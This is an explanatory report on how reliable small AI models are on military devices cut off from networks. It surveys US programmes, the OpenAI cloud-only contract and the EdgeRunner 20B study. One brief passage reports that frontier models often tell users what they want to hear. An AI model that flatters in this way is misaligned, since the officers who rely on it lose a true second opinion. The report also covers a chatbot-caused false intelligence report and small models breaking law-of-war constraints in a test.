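# Reliability of small AI models on military devices cut off from the network

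## What a unit loses when it cannot reach a larger model

Armed forces use two broad kinds of AI model near the front. Language models work on text, summarising reports, translating, and answering questions about manuals or orders. Perception models interpret sensor data, for instance by marking vehicles in drone footage. The most capable language models, called frontier models, run in data centres, and users reach them over a network. A unit without a network has to rely on a local model, which is small enough to run on hardware the unit carries, such as a laptop, a vehicle computer or a drone's processor.

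Militaries use the term DDIL (denied, disrupted, intermittent or limited) for conditions in which a unit cannot count on its communications. Some writers replace one of the Ds with "degraded" or "disconnected". A denied link carries nothing, a disrupted one breaks during use, an intermittent one comes and goes, and a limited one works but carries little. In any of these conditions, a unit loses some of its reachback, the ability to call on distant people, data or computers for help. Reachback includes querying a frontier model in a data centre or radioing an analyst at headquarters.

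### The models a unit can carry

A model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers learned in training. A language model handles text as tokens, fragments that average about four characters in English, and produces an answer one token at a time. Each token requires a pass through the weights (in some designs, only part of them), so a bigger model generally needs more memory and a faster processor. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which reduces the memory needed and speeds up the model. Distillation trains a smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Either method can reduce accuracy.

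Training an AI model takes huge datasets and a data centre, but a finished model can run on new data almost anywhere if it is small enough. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes smaller, specialised models that developers compress to fit embedded processors such as NVIDIA's Jetson. Its military examples are mostly perception models: a radar that classifies an incoming drone, or a vehicle sensor that flags the pattern of an ambush. The commentary makes a reasonable case that such models let a unit keep acting when its links fail, but it gives no figures for how often they are right.

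Frontier models stay in the data centre partly because of their size and partly because of contracts. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* quotes Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security lead, as saying that the company's Pentagon contract restricts it to a cloud interface, where customers send requests to models on distant servers. She presented this as a safeguard that keeps the models out of weapons and sensors. It also prevents a unit under that contract from carrying the model, even on a computer large enough to run it.

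### How a link is lost

*Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments* (Chan, Santry and Hawkins, 2025), a concept paper on command and control (C2) by US Army and British defence researchers, distinguishes planned from unplanned losses of connection. It attributes unplanned losses to adversaries, the environment and technical faults. Planned losses are those a unit chooses or expects. It may cut its own connections to stay hidden, or its drone may fly behind a mountain on a route the operators chose. The difference matters for a local model because a unit that plans for a loss has time to load documents and agree on who decides what. Otherwise, it has to work with whatever is already on the laptop.

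The most obvious hostile cause of a lost connection is jamming, in which an opponent transmits on the frequencies a radio uses so that the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. CSIS reports that both sides in Ukraine have jammed communications, often cutting frontline units off from their headquarters, and that Russian forces have also jammed GPS across whole areas. The white paper *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) reports that such breaks last from seconds to hours, and that terrain and the changing positions of satellites also cause them. It adds that network software built around a continuous connection fails silently in these conditions. Chan and colleagues note that soldiers often do not realise that their handheld radios have been impaired. If an application switched from a frontier model to a local one when the link dropped, and showed no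 sign of having done so, the staff would go on trusting its answers as much as they had trusted the larger model's.

Low bandwidth is probably more common than a complete loss of connection. Tactical radios have severely limited and variable bandwidth, so a link that carries text may be useless for video.

A unit may choose radio silence because transmitting can expose it to attack. Modern sensors can easily detect the antennas, generators and vehicles of a large command post, and CSIS cites the Ukrainian strikes on Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka as evidence of how quickly an army can find and destroy a post that reveals its position. Unlike a jammed unit, a unit under radio silence can still listen, so it could receive an intelligence broadcast but could not send a question to a distant model.

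The data centre at the far end of the link can fail too. In March 2026, during the war that followed US and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS said that drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that one landing nearby damaged a site in Bahrain (Kelvin Chan, Associated Press, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports outages in banking and payments. AWS divides each region into at least three physically separate availability zones (AZs), within 100 kilometres of one another, so that others can take over when one fails. But in April, disruption to a second zone in Bahrain made the whole region unavailable. In September, AWS said that it had exhausted every option for recovering what customers had not already moved,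 and that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (Reuters, in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*).

It is harder to establish whether Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened Amazon and other American technology companies a day before the April strike. Bahrain's Interior Ministry blamed Iranian aggression for a fire at a company's premises but did not name the company. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the Guard claimed a cruise-missile attack on the hub in July, but this is Iran's own account, and the region had already been out of service for months. Amazon attributes the disruption to the conflict and names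 no attacker. Whatever Iran intended, a military unit whose model ran only in that region would have lost access to it even with a perfect radio link.

A supplier might also end the service. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters he feared that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, might shut off access during an operation, according to Defense One. Planners have nonetheless assumed they would have a connection. Washington Technology's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* quotes a Marine colonel who in 2024 called the cloud the critical requirement for the Pentagon's joint command network. Marine Corps documents describe tests with degraded or denied communications, but Washington Technology found few details on whether any test cut the cloud connection itself.

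### An invented command post

The running example is an imaginary infantry company, and all figures about its equipment and performance are invented. Its command post has a rugged laptop with 16 GB of memory, a language model with 20 billion parameters, and a radio link that carries 64 kilobits per second for a few hours a day.

The weights alone would fill 40 GB at 16 bits per weight, a common format for newly trained models. At 4 bits they fill 10 GB, which leaves about 6 GB for the operating system, the maps and the model's working memory. So the company can carry this model only in quantized form.

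The link moves 8,000 bytes per second at best. At that speed, a one-page question of 3,000 characters takes less than half a second and a 2 MB photograph takes a little over four minutes. A fresh copy of the 10 GB model file would take about 116 days with three hours of perfect connection a day. The link is therefore fast enough to exchange written questions and answers with a frontier model, but the unit can't do this during the 21 hours a day when it has no connection.

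### Four things reachback supplies

A unit that loses its link loses access to a more capable model. It also stops receiving new information, independent checks on the local model's outputs, and monitoring by the people who maintain the system.

A unit that cannot reach a larger model loses capability. For example, the company's supply sergeant asks how far four vehicles can go on the fuel they have, given a detour and different rates of consumption. A frontier model works through the steps correctly, but the local model skips one and gives a range that is too long. There is no good general figure for this gap. Sherman Williams, an investor in defence startups, told Defense One that a model "85% as capable" which runs on a DDIL network beats a frontier model that nobody can reach. He offered no measurement, and the percentage means little without a list of the tasks that make up the missing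 15%. He also compares the local model with one the unit cannot reach, when it should be compared with whatever the unit would do without it. If the sergeant would have worked out the correct range with a consumption table and a pencil, the local model has made things worse.

Stale information produces a different error. If engineers close a bridge at noon, a model working from the morning's reports could route a convoy over it at two o'clock. A frontier model with the same reports could make the same mistake, so improving the model would not fix it. Missing information can be worse than old information. According to Washington Technology, Anthropic has argued that models of this type may hallucinate the missing pieces, presenting false statements as fact. Reconnecting does not fix everything immediately. Chan and colleagues point out that different parts of a network come back with conflicting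 versions of the same data. Software needs timestamps to put the versions in order, and commanders need a rule for what to send first in case the link drops again.

The loss of an independent check is the easiest to overlook, because the local model makes no more errors than it did before. With a link, an officer at battalion might see the fuel estimate and question it, or a second model might recalculate it. Without a link, more of the local model's errors affect decisions. The way the model responds can also make errors harder for the people at the post to catch. Pete Walker, a retired Navy commander with a doctorate in cognitive science, told Defense One that big frontier models often tell users what they want to hear. If the local model does the same, a tired officer who asks it to confirm a plan can't treat its agreement as a second opinion.

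Engineers who monitor a connected service can see complaints accumulate over weeks and correct the fault behind them. If two hundred disconnected companies carry the same model file, and the model misreads one format of grid reference, each company has to discover the fault alone and may miss it. The data that would help with a repair is also stuck at the front. Training needs computing power in the same place as large amounts of raw data, as Chan and colleagues observe, so either the data has to travel back or the computers have to go forward.

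These losses also differ in how much a few hours of connection can restore. The company's radio can easily send a day's error log in plain text, so some monitoring is still possible. The unit can also queue difficult questions for the larger model if the decision can wait, but a check that arrives after the convoy has left can help only with the next convoy.

Jamming takes little capability away from a drone's perception model, which has a fraction of a second to classify each frame and usually runs on board even when the link is good. But the drone loses contact with the operator who was watching the video and would have seen that the "tank" was a tractor. It also stops receiving corrections from the developers and news that the enemy has begun to cover its vehicles with cages or netting.

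### Three parts of reliability

Reliability here has three parts. The model's output has to be correct for the task at the time of use, not just consistent with the last information it received. The model also has to signal when it may be wrong, either by stating a confidence that matches how often it is right (calibration) or by giving no answer (abstention). Finally, it has to run fast enough to be useful with the power the unit has and in the heat where the unit operates. A detector that needs two seconds for each video frame fails on the third part, even if its labels are accurate.

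A single accuracy score doesn't show how often a model fails to answer or whether it flags its wrong answers, so it can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose two models are tested on 100 questions each. Model A's laptop overheats, and 10 questions go unanswered. Of its 90 answers, 72 are right and 18 are wrong. It marks 25 answers as doubtful, including 15 of the wrong ones. Model B answers all 100 questions, gets 85 right and never expresses doubt.

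| Of 100 questions (invented figures) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No answer, laptop down | 10 | 0 |
| Answer marked as doubtful | 25 | 0 |
| Right, with no mark | 62 | 85 |
| Wrong, with no mark | 3 | 15 |

Model B is more accurate and always gives an answer, but it also produces five times as many wrong answers, with nothing to distinguish them from the right ones. Which model serves the company better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and on whether anyone has time to work through the 35 questions that Model A leaves open. B may well be better for choosing a radio frequency from a list, while A is probably better for the fuel estimate. A good link makes B more suitable than it would be otherwise, because battalion might catch some of its 15 errors. Without the link, the staff have to rely partly on the model's own signal of doubt to catch errors, so a model that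 seemed acceptable with a connection may not be acceptable without one.

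## What armed forces are putting on disconnected devices

The US armed forces have announced several ways of running AI models on devices without a network, and troops have tried some of them. Officials say these devices work at the edge, or the tactical edge, meaning close to the fighting and far from any data centre. In the table, "announced" means a service or company has only described or ordered the effort, "tried" means troops have used it in an exercise or a pilot, and "in regular use" means units depend on it for daily work. None of the five efforts has clearly reached regular use by disconnected units. EdgeRunner comes closest, because anyone with a Defense Department email address can download it.

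| Effort | What it would put near the front | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Project ARIA's model armory (Army) | Models that units request and adapt | Announced |
| Next Generation Command and Control (Army) | Models that find targets and sort staff data | Tried in exercises |
| EdgeRunner (commercial product) | An assistant on a laptop | On offer since July 2025; extent of use unpublished |
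| Special Operations Command Pacific with AWS | Small computing clusters with smaller models | In a pilot |
| Project Dynamis and Ditto (Marines) | A network between nearby devices | Evaluation announced |

### The Army's model armory

Project ARIA (Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence) grew out of a September 2025 exercise in which the Army presented operational problems to about 20 technology and industrial executives. One of the project's three teams is building what the U.S. Army's *Harnessing AI for the future* (2026) calls a "model armory", to serve every level from data centres to the front. David Fitzgerald, the deputy under secretary in charge, compared it to an arms room where soldiers draw the weapon they need. In Federal News Network's *Army's Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force*, he gave the example of a user who asks for a vision model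 that can spot particular vehicles in a particular region in the current weather. The model then stays in the armory, where other units can take and adapt it.

A unit would have to download its model before losing its connection, or get it from a nearby copy of the library. Over the invented company's radio, which is connected for three hours a day, a 50 MB perception model would take about an hour and three quarters. The 10 GB language model would take about 350 hours, or nearly four months. Adaptation is a harder problem. If one battalion adjusts a vehicle detector for snow and another downloads it for use in a wet forest, the first battalion's good results are poor evidence of how it will perform for the second. Someone has to test the adapted version again. The start-up webAI is helping to build the infrastructure for assessing and delivering models. In these accounts, neither the Army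 nor webAI says what a model must score before a soldier can download it.

Jason Rathje, who runs webAI's public-sector business, told Federal News Network that the underlying system "doesn't really exist broadly today in the military or the commercial market". The armory is still only planned. Song (2026) reports in *Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA* that the Army's leaders had approved the teams' plans by January, and that officials later spoke of full capability within a year.

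### Target-finding in two divisions

The Army has gone further with Next Generation Command and Control, its project to bring commercial software into command posts. The 4th Infantry Division has tried a prototype in its Ivy Sting exercises in Colorado, and the 25th Infantry Division has tried one in its Lightning Surge exercises. Heininger (2025) reports in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* that the 4th Division trained models to go through sensor data and nominate targets. The commander then reviews the information and decides whether to order a fire mission.

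That review can catch a tractor that the model flagged as a tank, but a tank that the model missed will go unnoticed unless somebody is also watching the raw sensor data, which is the work the model is meant to spare soldiers. Heininger does not report how many errors of either kind occurred, whether the models ran on the division's own hardware, or what happened to them when a link dropped.

She opens with the line "There are no algorithms in foxholes – yet". She quotes Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages data and AI for the Army's command networks, explaining that storage and computing power hardly limit AI at the strategic level, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story". Exercises with the two divisions are supposed to help the Army decide which models belong at which level, from corps down to company. Joe Welch, who oversees the purchasing, also wants soldiers and developers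 to be able to fine-tune models at the edge by training them a little further on local data. This would help a detector recognize a new enemy vehicle, but the division would then have a model that differs from the one the Army tested.

It is less clear whether other Army projects run on disconnected devices. In July 2026 the Army took COA-GPT, a program that drafts and compares courses of action, to a large exercise at Fort Irwin in California, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. A planning aid can run on a distant server as easily as on a laptop, so its use at the exercise doesn't show that it works offline. A $999,000 prize challenge for AI tools that help treat casualties explicitly calls for offline use. *Rescue Reimagined* (Hepburn, 2026) describes the aim as portable triage aids for medics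 and untrained users in DDIL conditions. The challenge is a request for products, and a demanding one, because untrained users are the least able to notice bad advice.

### An assistant for the laptop

EdgeRunner AI, a company in Washington State, opened its assistant to all US military users in July 2025, free of charge. According to Military Embedded Systems' *AI assistant for warfighters is now in beta for military users* (2025), the software runs on Windows or macOS with no outside connection. It can answer questions, summarise, translate, transcribe speech and write code. It can also look up passages in the user's own documents and give them to the model along with the question, a technique called retrieval. Adapters, which are small files of extra weights, tune the model for jobs such as logistics, maintenance or combat medicine.

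At launch, the model had 24 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they fill 12 GB, which would leave 4 GB for everything else on the invented company's laptop. In September 2025, EdgeRunner AI added smaller agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for the user. Its *EdgeRunner Announces New Military Agents in Public Beta* (2025) presents them as suitable for ordinary consumer laptops. EdgeRunner AI has since released another offline assistant, WarClaw, which The Defense Post's *A Warfighter's 'Digital Adjutant'* describes as able to work anywhere from a base to a forward position.

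So the invented company could have a local model tomorrow. It is much less clear whether real companies at the front depend on one, because the customers EdgeRunner AI names do desk work. EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force to Develop Domain-Specific AI Agents* describes a six-month project to speed up purchasing. An Air Force officer quoted in an EdgeRunner AI press release, who described himself as a headquarters staff officer, praised one of its models for searching the annual defence budget law. He can check the model's answers against the law itself, but a medic who asks about a drug dose during a bombardment probably can't check the answer.

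### Small clusters and local networks

A computer at battalion or brigade level can sit between the data centre and the laptop. Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* describes a trial of this kind at Special Operations Command Pacific, where Bala Selvam became chief technical officer in early 2025. He first took away the staff's computers, wrote each person's job on a whiteboard, and returned tools only when someone could say what they were for. He had expected senior leaders to list hundreds of tasks, but they listed about ten.

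Selvam then worked with Joshua Hobgood of AWS on clusters that would each serve a battalion, in place of larger ones built for divisions of 20,000 or more. (Defense One also calls the new clusters brigade-sized, so the scale may not be settled.) Smaller clusters need less power, and the planners hope an enemy would find them harder to target. At first the two men assumed the connection would last until fighting began and that most inference (running a trained model on new data) would happen in Amazon's cloud. They later came to think smaller models could do more of the work in the field. The change is notable because Amazon sells cloud computing, but neither man gave a measurement to support it.

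A unit that relies on a battalion cluster can also lose its link to it. If the hypothetical company reaches its battalion by radio, a jammer between the two cuts it off from the cluster just as it would from a data centre. Defense One reports that "some of these new workflows" have already been used in the war on Iran. But Cameron Stanley, the official it quotes on this point, was describing a central Pentagon platform that took in dozens of new data feeds, so his account doesn't show how a small cluster would perform under jamming.

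In July 2026 the software company Ditto announced that Project Dynamis, the Marine Corps part of the Pentagon's joint command network, would evaluate its product. Ditto's software passes data directly between devices over whatever connections the unit has, including radios, Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. With most networked software, two phones in the same tent exchange data through a distant server, and if they can't reach the server they can't exchange anything. Eric Hanft, who runs Ditto's public-sector business, told Washington Technology that the company had already run experiments with American special operations troops.

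Such a network could restore some of the checking a unit loses when it loses reachback. The supply sergeant could send the fuel estimate to an officer in another vehicle, who might see that it is too high. But if the officer only asks a second copy of the same model, the answer is likely to contain the same mistake. Bluetooth and Wi-Fi are also radio transmissions, so a unit keeping radio silence would have to turn them off.

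### The dispute over where models should run

In late February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the company's account of the terms. Under this cloud-only contract, which Katrina Mulligan presented as a safeguard, OpenAI runs its own safety software around the models. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon has to carry its model on board, so a model that never leaves the cloud can't power one. The arrangement also lets OpenAI run and update classifiers, programs that screen how people use the model, to check that the military keeps to the agreed limits.

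The argument works best for a drone that has to find its target while someone is jamming it. It works less well for a weapon with a good link, which could in principle send pictures to a distant model and get instructions back. Any restriction on that use has to come from the contract, and the published wording bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Keeping a model off the battlefield also doesn't prevent it from helping to choose targets for weapons that people fire. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran.

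Defence start-ups see the same restriction as a defect. Dan Tadross of Scale AI, a former Marine, said in Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* that in a war against an enemy with advanced jamming he could not radio back to the mainland or even to an advanced post, and suggested using a smaller model on a laptop. Rathje told Defense One that military customers want "sovereignty", meaning control over the model, the data and the computers. All these people have something to sell, but serving officers make a similar point. Major Christopher Clark, who leads AI for the Marine Corps, said in GovCIO's *How the Marine Corps Is Building a High-Tech Future Fleet* that AI must fit the physical and technical limits of front-line vehicles and equipment.

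The start-ups are right that a cloud model is useless to a unit that can't reach the cloud, but a smaller model isn't necessarily good enough to replace it. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company did not think it safe for the military to rely on its models in combat, and those are among the most capable models available. Trusting a model shrunk to fit a laptop more than those would require strong evidence, at least outside a narrow task. Cloud models are also easier to supervise, because OpenAI can correct a fault in a model it hosts.

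OpenAI also publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) summarises a WIRED article on the interest of the military and its contractors in running them offline. A contractor who puts such a model on a laptop doesn't need OpenAI's cloud, and OpenAI can't screen its use there or switch it off. The cloud-only terms therefore cover the models that OpenAI supplies under the contract, but not these downloaded ones. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), two defence companies planned to use OpenAI's technology to turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions for a drone swarm. Unnamed sources said that it would have no part in flying the drones, weapons integration or targeting authority. But a model that transcribes one digit of a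 grid reference wrongly could still send the drones to the wrong place.

### Whether the terms have changed

OpenAI amended the agreement within days, but the published changes concern surveillance of Americans, as do those described in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The cloud-only wording was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. Meanwhile, the Pentagon widened its access to such models in two steps, both of which help only people who have a connection. In May it cleared eight companies, including OpenAI, to deploy AI on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). In August it added a military version of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its website for generative AI. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), officials said they did not want to use the site's models for combat.

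The signed contract is harder to check. The Intercept sued for the documents and received an amendment dated 27 February, but the government had blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight". The amendment allows OpenAI engineers to work with combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region. Another document included a clause calling for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they seldom decline a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed this document was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say it was a draft and that no signed contract contains the clause.

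OpenAI's spokesman told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement forbids using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons, but he did not mention the cloud. Public evidence suggests the cloud-only term still applies, though this relies on the company's word.

### Other countries

The public sources on these American programmes contain very little about other countries' programmes. Hanft told Washington Technology that Ditto had run experiments with Nordic forces, but he did not say which countries took part or what the experiments found. Asked about Ukraine, he said only that the company had worked in the past with organisations operating there. Ukraine's AI guidance for drones relies on perception models, so it is weak evidence about whether soldiers there use compact language models. The paper on lost connections by Chan and colleagues had British authors, but it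 is a concept paper and does not show that any system has been fielded.

American companies and trade reporters have little reason to describe the AI models that Britain, Israel or China puts on military laptops, and those governments may have good reasons to keep them secret. Those countries' programmes could be behind the American ones or well ahead of them.

### What the programmes publish about failures

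None of the accounts of these five efforts includes a failure rate in use, and the available figures come from elsewhere. EdgeRunner AI claims that a model it built with an Army AI unit cut error rates by up to 37% on six new Army tests, according to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*, but the partners wrote those tests. Fitzgerald told Federal News Network that an AI tool gathered budget information in a few minutes, with results similar to those of three people who had taken about two weeks. That tool belongs to ARIA's budget team, which moved its databases into the cloud so that AI could reach them. Its success doesn't show how well a vehicle detector from the model armory would work in the rain.

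Some secrecy is reasonable, because an army that published the conditions in which its target detector fails would tell the enemy how to hide. It could still publish how many units use a language model for supply questions, how often their laptops were out of action, and how many answers staff had to correct.

Programme managers may not have those numbers either, because a disconnected laptop's error log reaches them only if someone sends it back. Suppose 200 companies each catch one serious error a month, but only one report in twenty reaches the developer. The developer would see ten reports a month, the same number as if the model had made only ten errors and all of them had been reported. A short list of complaints about an offline model is therefore weak evidence that it works, unless the programme also knows how many units used it, how often, and how many of them sent anything back.

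## Deciding which tasks a local model may take on

A unit can sort its work before it loses the link by asking three questions about each task:

1. Is the information the answer needs in the input, or must the model recall it from training?
2. Can the user check the answer on the spot?
3. What does a wrong answer cost if nobody notices it?

The third answer determines how strict to be about the other two. If an unnoticed error would have only minor consequences, the model can answer from memory and nobody needs to check. If the consequences would be serious but a check is quick, the model can do the task as long as a person checks the result. If the consequences would be serious and nobody can check, the model shouldn't have the task, even if it is usually right. Having the information in the input should make errors rarer and easier to trace, but it doesn't replace the check.

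A case from the spring of 2026 bears on all three questions. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after a report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The chatbot combined public material with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding in the standard report format. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the underlying information and found the mistake, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*.

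The account relies on unnamed sources, and nothing in it suggests that the chatbot was a local model. But the chatbot got the cargo wrong even though the analyst had given it intelligence to work from. Officials eventually checked the claim, so a check was possible. A unit answering the second question should therefore say who will do the checking and when.

### Five tasks for the invented company

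The table applies the questions to five tasks that the infantry company might give its laptop or its drone.

| Task | Where the information is | Check on the spot | Cost of an unnoticed error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a captured note | In the note | Poor if nobody reads the language | Anything from nothing to an ambush | Use it to choose which notes a linguist sees first |
| Summarising 30 patrol reports | In the reports | Good for what the summary includes, poor for what it omits | A missed warning | Use it, with a report number on every line |
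| Finding a maintenance step | In the manual, if the laptop holds it | Good if the software shows the page | A damaged vehicle or a crash | Use it to find the page |
| Recalling a drug dose | In the weights | None during treatment | A death | Don't use it |
| Nominating a target | Partly in the image | Partial | Deaths | Use it only to show a person where to look |

If the captured note says that a track is not mined and the model drops the "not", a soldier who can't read the language won't see the error, though he can check the times and grid references against the original. Translation takes skill as well as information. Mario Roberts, the chief AI officer for Army Intelligence, says translation and imagery tasks make AI slower to field at the tactical edge than in staff work such as finance, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Intelligence’s CAIO Talks Military AI Workforce Gaps* (2026).

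An officer can check each line of a summary against its source, but this won't reveal what the summary left out. If the model must write a line for every report, including those with nothing significant, the officer can check that 30 reports produced 30 lines. The count won't show whether the model picked out the right information from each report. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a military AI tool that cut the time for a spot report (a short account of something just observed) from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The article gives no error rate and no indication that the tool works offline. If checking took another 15 minutes, most of the time saved would be lost.

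A local model's suitability for the maintenance task depends on whether the manual is stored on the laptop. If it is, the mechanic can ask for the tightening torque of a wheel nut, open the page the model found, and read the figure there. Otherwise, the model has to recall the figure, which makes the task much more like recalling a drug dose.

A medic treating a casualty under fire has no time to notice that a local model has given a dose ten times too high. She could carry a printed dose card instead, so the model is worth using only if it is more reliable than the card, not just more reliable than her memory.

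Target nomination may require information that is missing from the input. A picture of a vehicle, for example, may not show whether civilians are sheltering behind it. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine language models handle such dilemmas in 136 written scenarios, drawn from real conflicts since 1945 and stripped of names. The researchers measured the share of legal constraints that each model's recommendation respected. The leading closed models mostly complied with the law of war, but small models meant for edge devices broke it at rates approaching 70%. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers removed information from the scenarios, and a unit that has lost its link is likely to be short of information too.

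The 70% figure is a strong reason not to let a small language model choose what to attack. However, it doesn't describe ordinary missions, because Li and colleagues built dilemmas such as human shields into the scenarios. It also doesn't apply to a drone's vehicle detector, which makes no recommendations.

### What the EdgeRunner 20B study measured

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published case for letting a local model answer military questions from memory, and it comes from a company that sells such a model. The researchers started with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, and trained it further on 1.6 million question-and-answer records. Language models produced those records from military documents and websites. One model summarised each document, a second wrote questions and answers from its passages, and a third approved,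 repaired or discarded them.

The researchers then compared the result with GPT-5, one of the strongest frontier models at the time, on four test sets. The combat-arms set has 180 questions, mostly about infantry work. The other three sets have 446 questions for combat medics, 142 on cyber operations and 5,000 on general military knowledge. The models received each question without any supporting document, so the tests measured recall. Another language model compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it correct, partly correct or incorrect.

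Both models ran at low, medium and high reasoning settings, which control how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. FitzGerald and colleagues publish only relative errors. In the table below, GPT-5's errors at medium reasoning are set to 100 on each test set. Each cell gives EdgeRunner 20B's figure first and GPT-5's second.

| Test set | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
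|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 96 v. 101 (p = 0.752) | 73 v. 100 (p = 0.102) | 72 v. 110 (p = 0.023) |
| Combat medic | 122 v. 133 (p = 0.574) | 132 v. 100 (p = 0.082) | 152 v. 90 (p = 0.002) |
| Cyber | 204 v. 165 (p = 0.512) | 139 v. 100 (p = 0.420) | 143 v. 157 (p = 0.805) |
| General military | 110 v. 104 (p = 0.002) | 95 v. 100 (p = 0.003) | 94 v. 99 (p = 0.005) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. FitzGerald and colleagues declare a winner when it is below 0.05 and a tie otherwise. By that rule, EdgeRunner 20B wins three of the twelve comparisons, GPT-5 wins two, and seven are ties.

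GPT-5 won several comparisons, including the combat-medic set at high reasoning, where EdgeRunner 20B made about 69% more errors. EdgeRunner's errors on this set also rose with each increase in reasoning, although the margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance. A medic who chose the highest setting for the most important questions would have been using the one with the worst measured result.

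The extra training did little measurable harm to general ability. On six public benchmarks, the only statistically significant loss against gpt-oss-20b was in school arithmetic at low reasoning effort. The trained model made about 29% more errors on these problems, which are similar to the supply sergeant's fuel estimate.

### Why a tie does not show parity

The paper's title claims "military task parity" with GPT-5, and its abstract says that EdgeRunner 20B matches or exceeds GPT-5 with at least 95% statistical significance, apart from the two losses. But the seven ties can't support a claim to match GPT-5 at that level of significance. A tie means only that the test failed to show a difference, and small tests often miss real differences.

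On the cyber set at medium reasoning, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5, which counted as a tie. A rough calculation from the p-value gives a 95% range from about 56% fewer errors to about 135% more, so EdgeRunner 20B could be much better than GPT-5 or make more than twice as many errors. The researchers ran each cyber question three times, which evens out variation between a model's answers to the same question but doesn't replace a larger set of questions.

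Showing parity would have required stating beforehand the largest acceptable difference, say 10% more errors, and then showing that the whole range stayed below it. The general military set is big enough for this. At medium reasoning, the same calculation gives a range of about 2% to 9% fewer errors than GPT-5, which supports the claim for that set and setting.

Making twelve comparisons also raises the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by luck. A common and rather strict correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.004. Both of GPT-5's wins remain significant at that threshold, but only one of EdgeRunner 20B's does, the one at medium reasoning on the general military set.

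EdgeRunner AI built the tests in a way that probably favours its own model. It made three of the four test sets by adapting the process that had produced the training records, and three Army officers then vetted the questions and answers. The researchers removed questions whose wording closely matched a training record, but such a filter can miss questions that cover the same fact in different words. A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber set from scratch, and EdgeRunner 20B won none of the comparisons on it. The paper also does not report checking the judge model's marks against human marks.

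To sort tasks, the company most needs the absolute scores, which are missing. If GPT-5 got 10 of the 142 cyber questions wrong, 39% more errors would be 14, and if it got 50 wrong, 39% more would be about 70. A model that made 14 errors might be usable for some purposes, but one that made 70 would be wrong about half the time. Similarly, a medic who knows only that a local model matches GPT-5 can't tell how often either model is wrong.

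The questions may not match the medic's needs either. The sample medic question in the paper is about disease prevention under a field-sanitation manual, so a good score on such questions would be weak evidence that a model can give correct drug doses. FitzGerald and colleagues also say that an edge model can match or exceed a cloud model on vehicle maintenance, but they had no maintenance test and list one as future work.

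GPT-5 is no longer the right comparison for a unit working out what it loses when it is cut off from the network. The study used the August 2025 version, and OpenAI and its competitors have since released stronger models.

FitzGerald and colleagues concede that small models may be worse overall, but argue that the military needs them anyway because an enemy can destroy a data centre or its connections and security rules keep classified data off public networks. These are good reasons to carry a local model, but they aren't evidence that it is accurate. The researchers keep the test sets closed, citing national security, and invite any US military member or civil servant to request an audit of the data and methods. The Army could request one before relying on the scores, but independent academics and allied officers can't.

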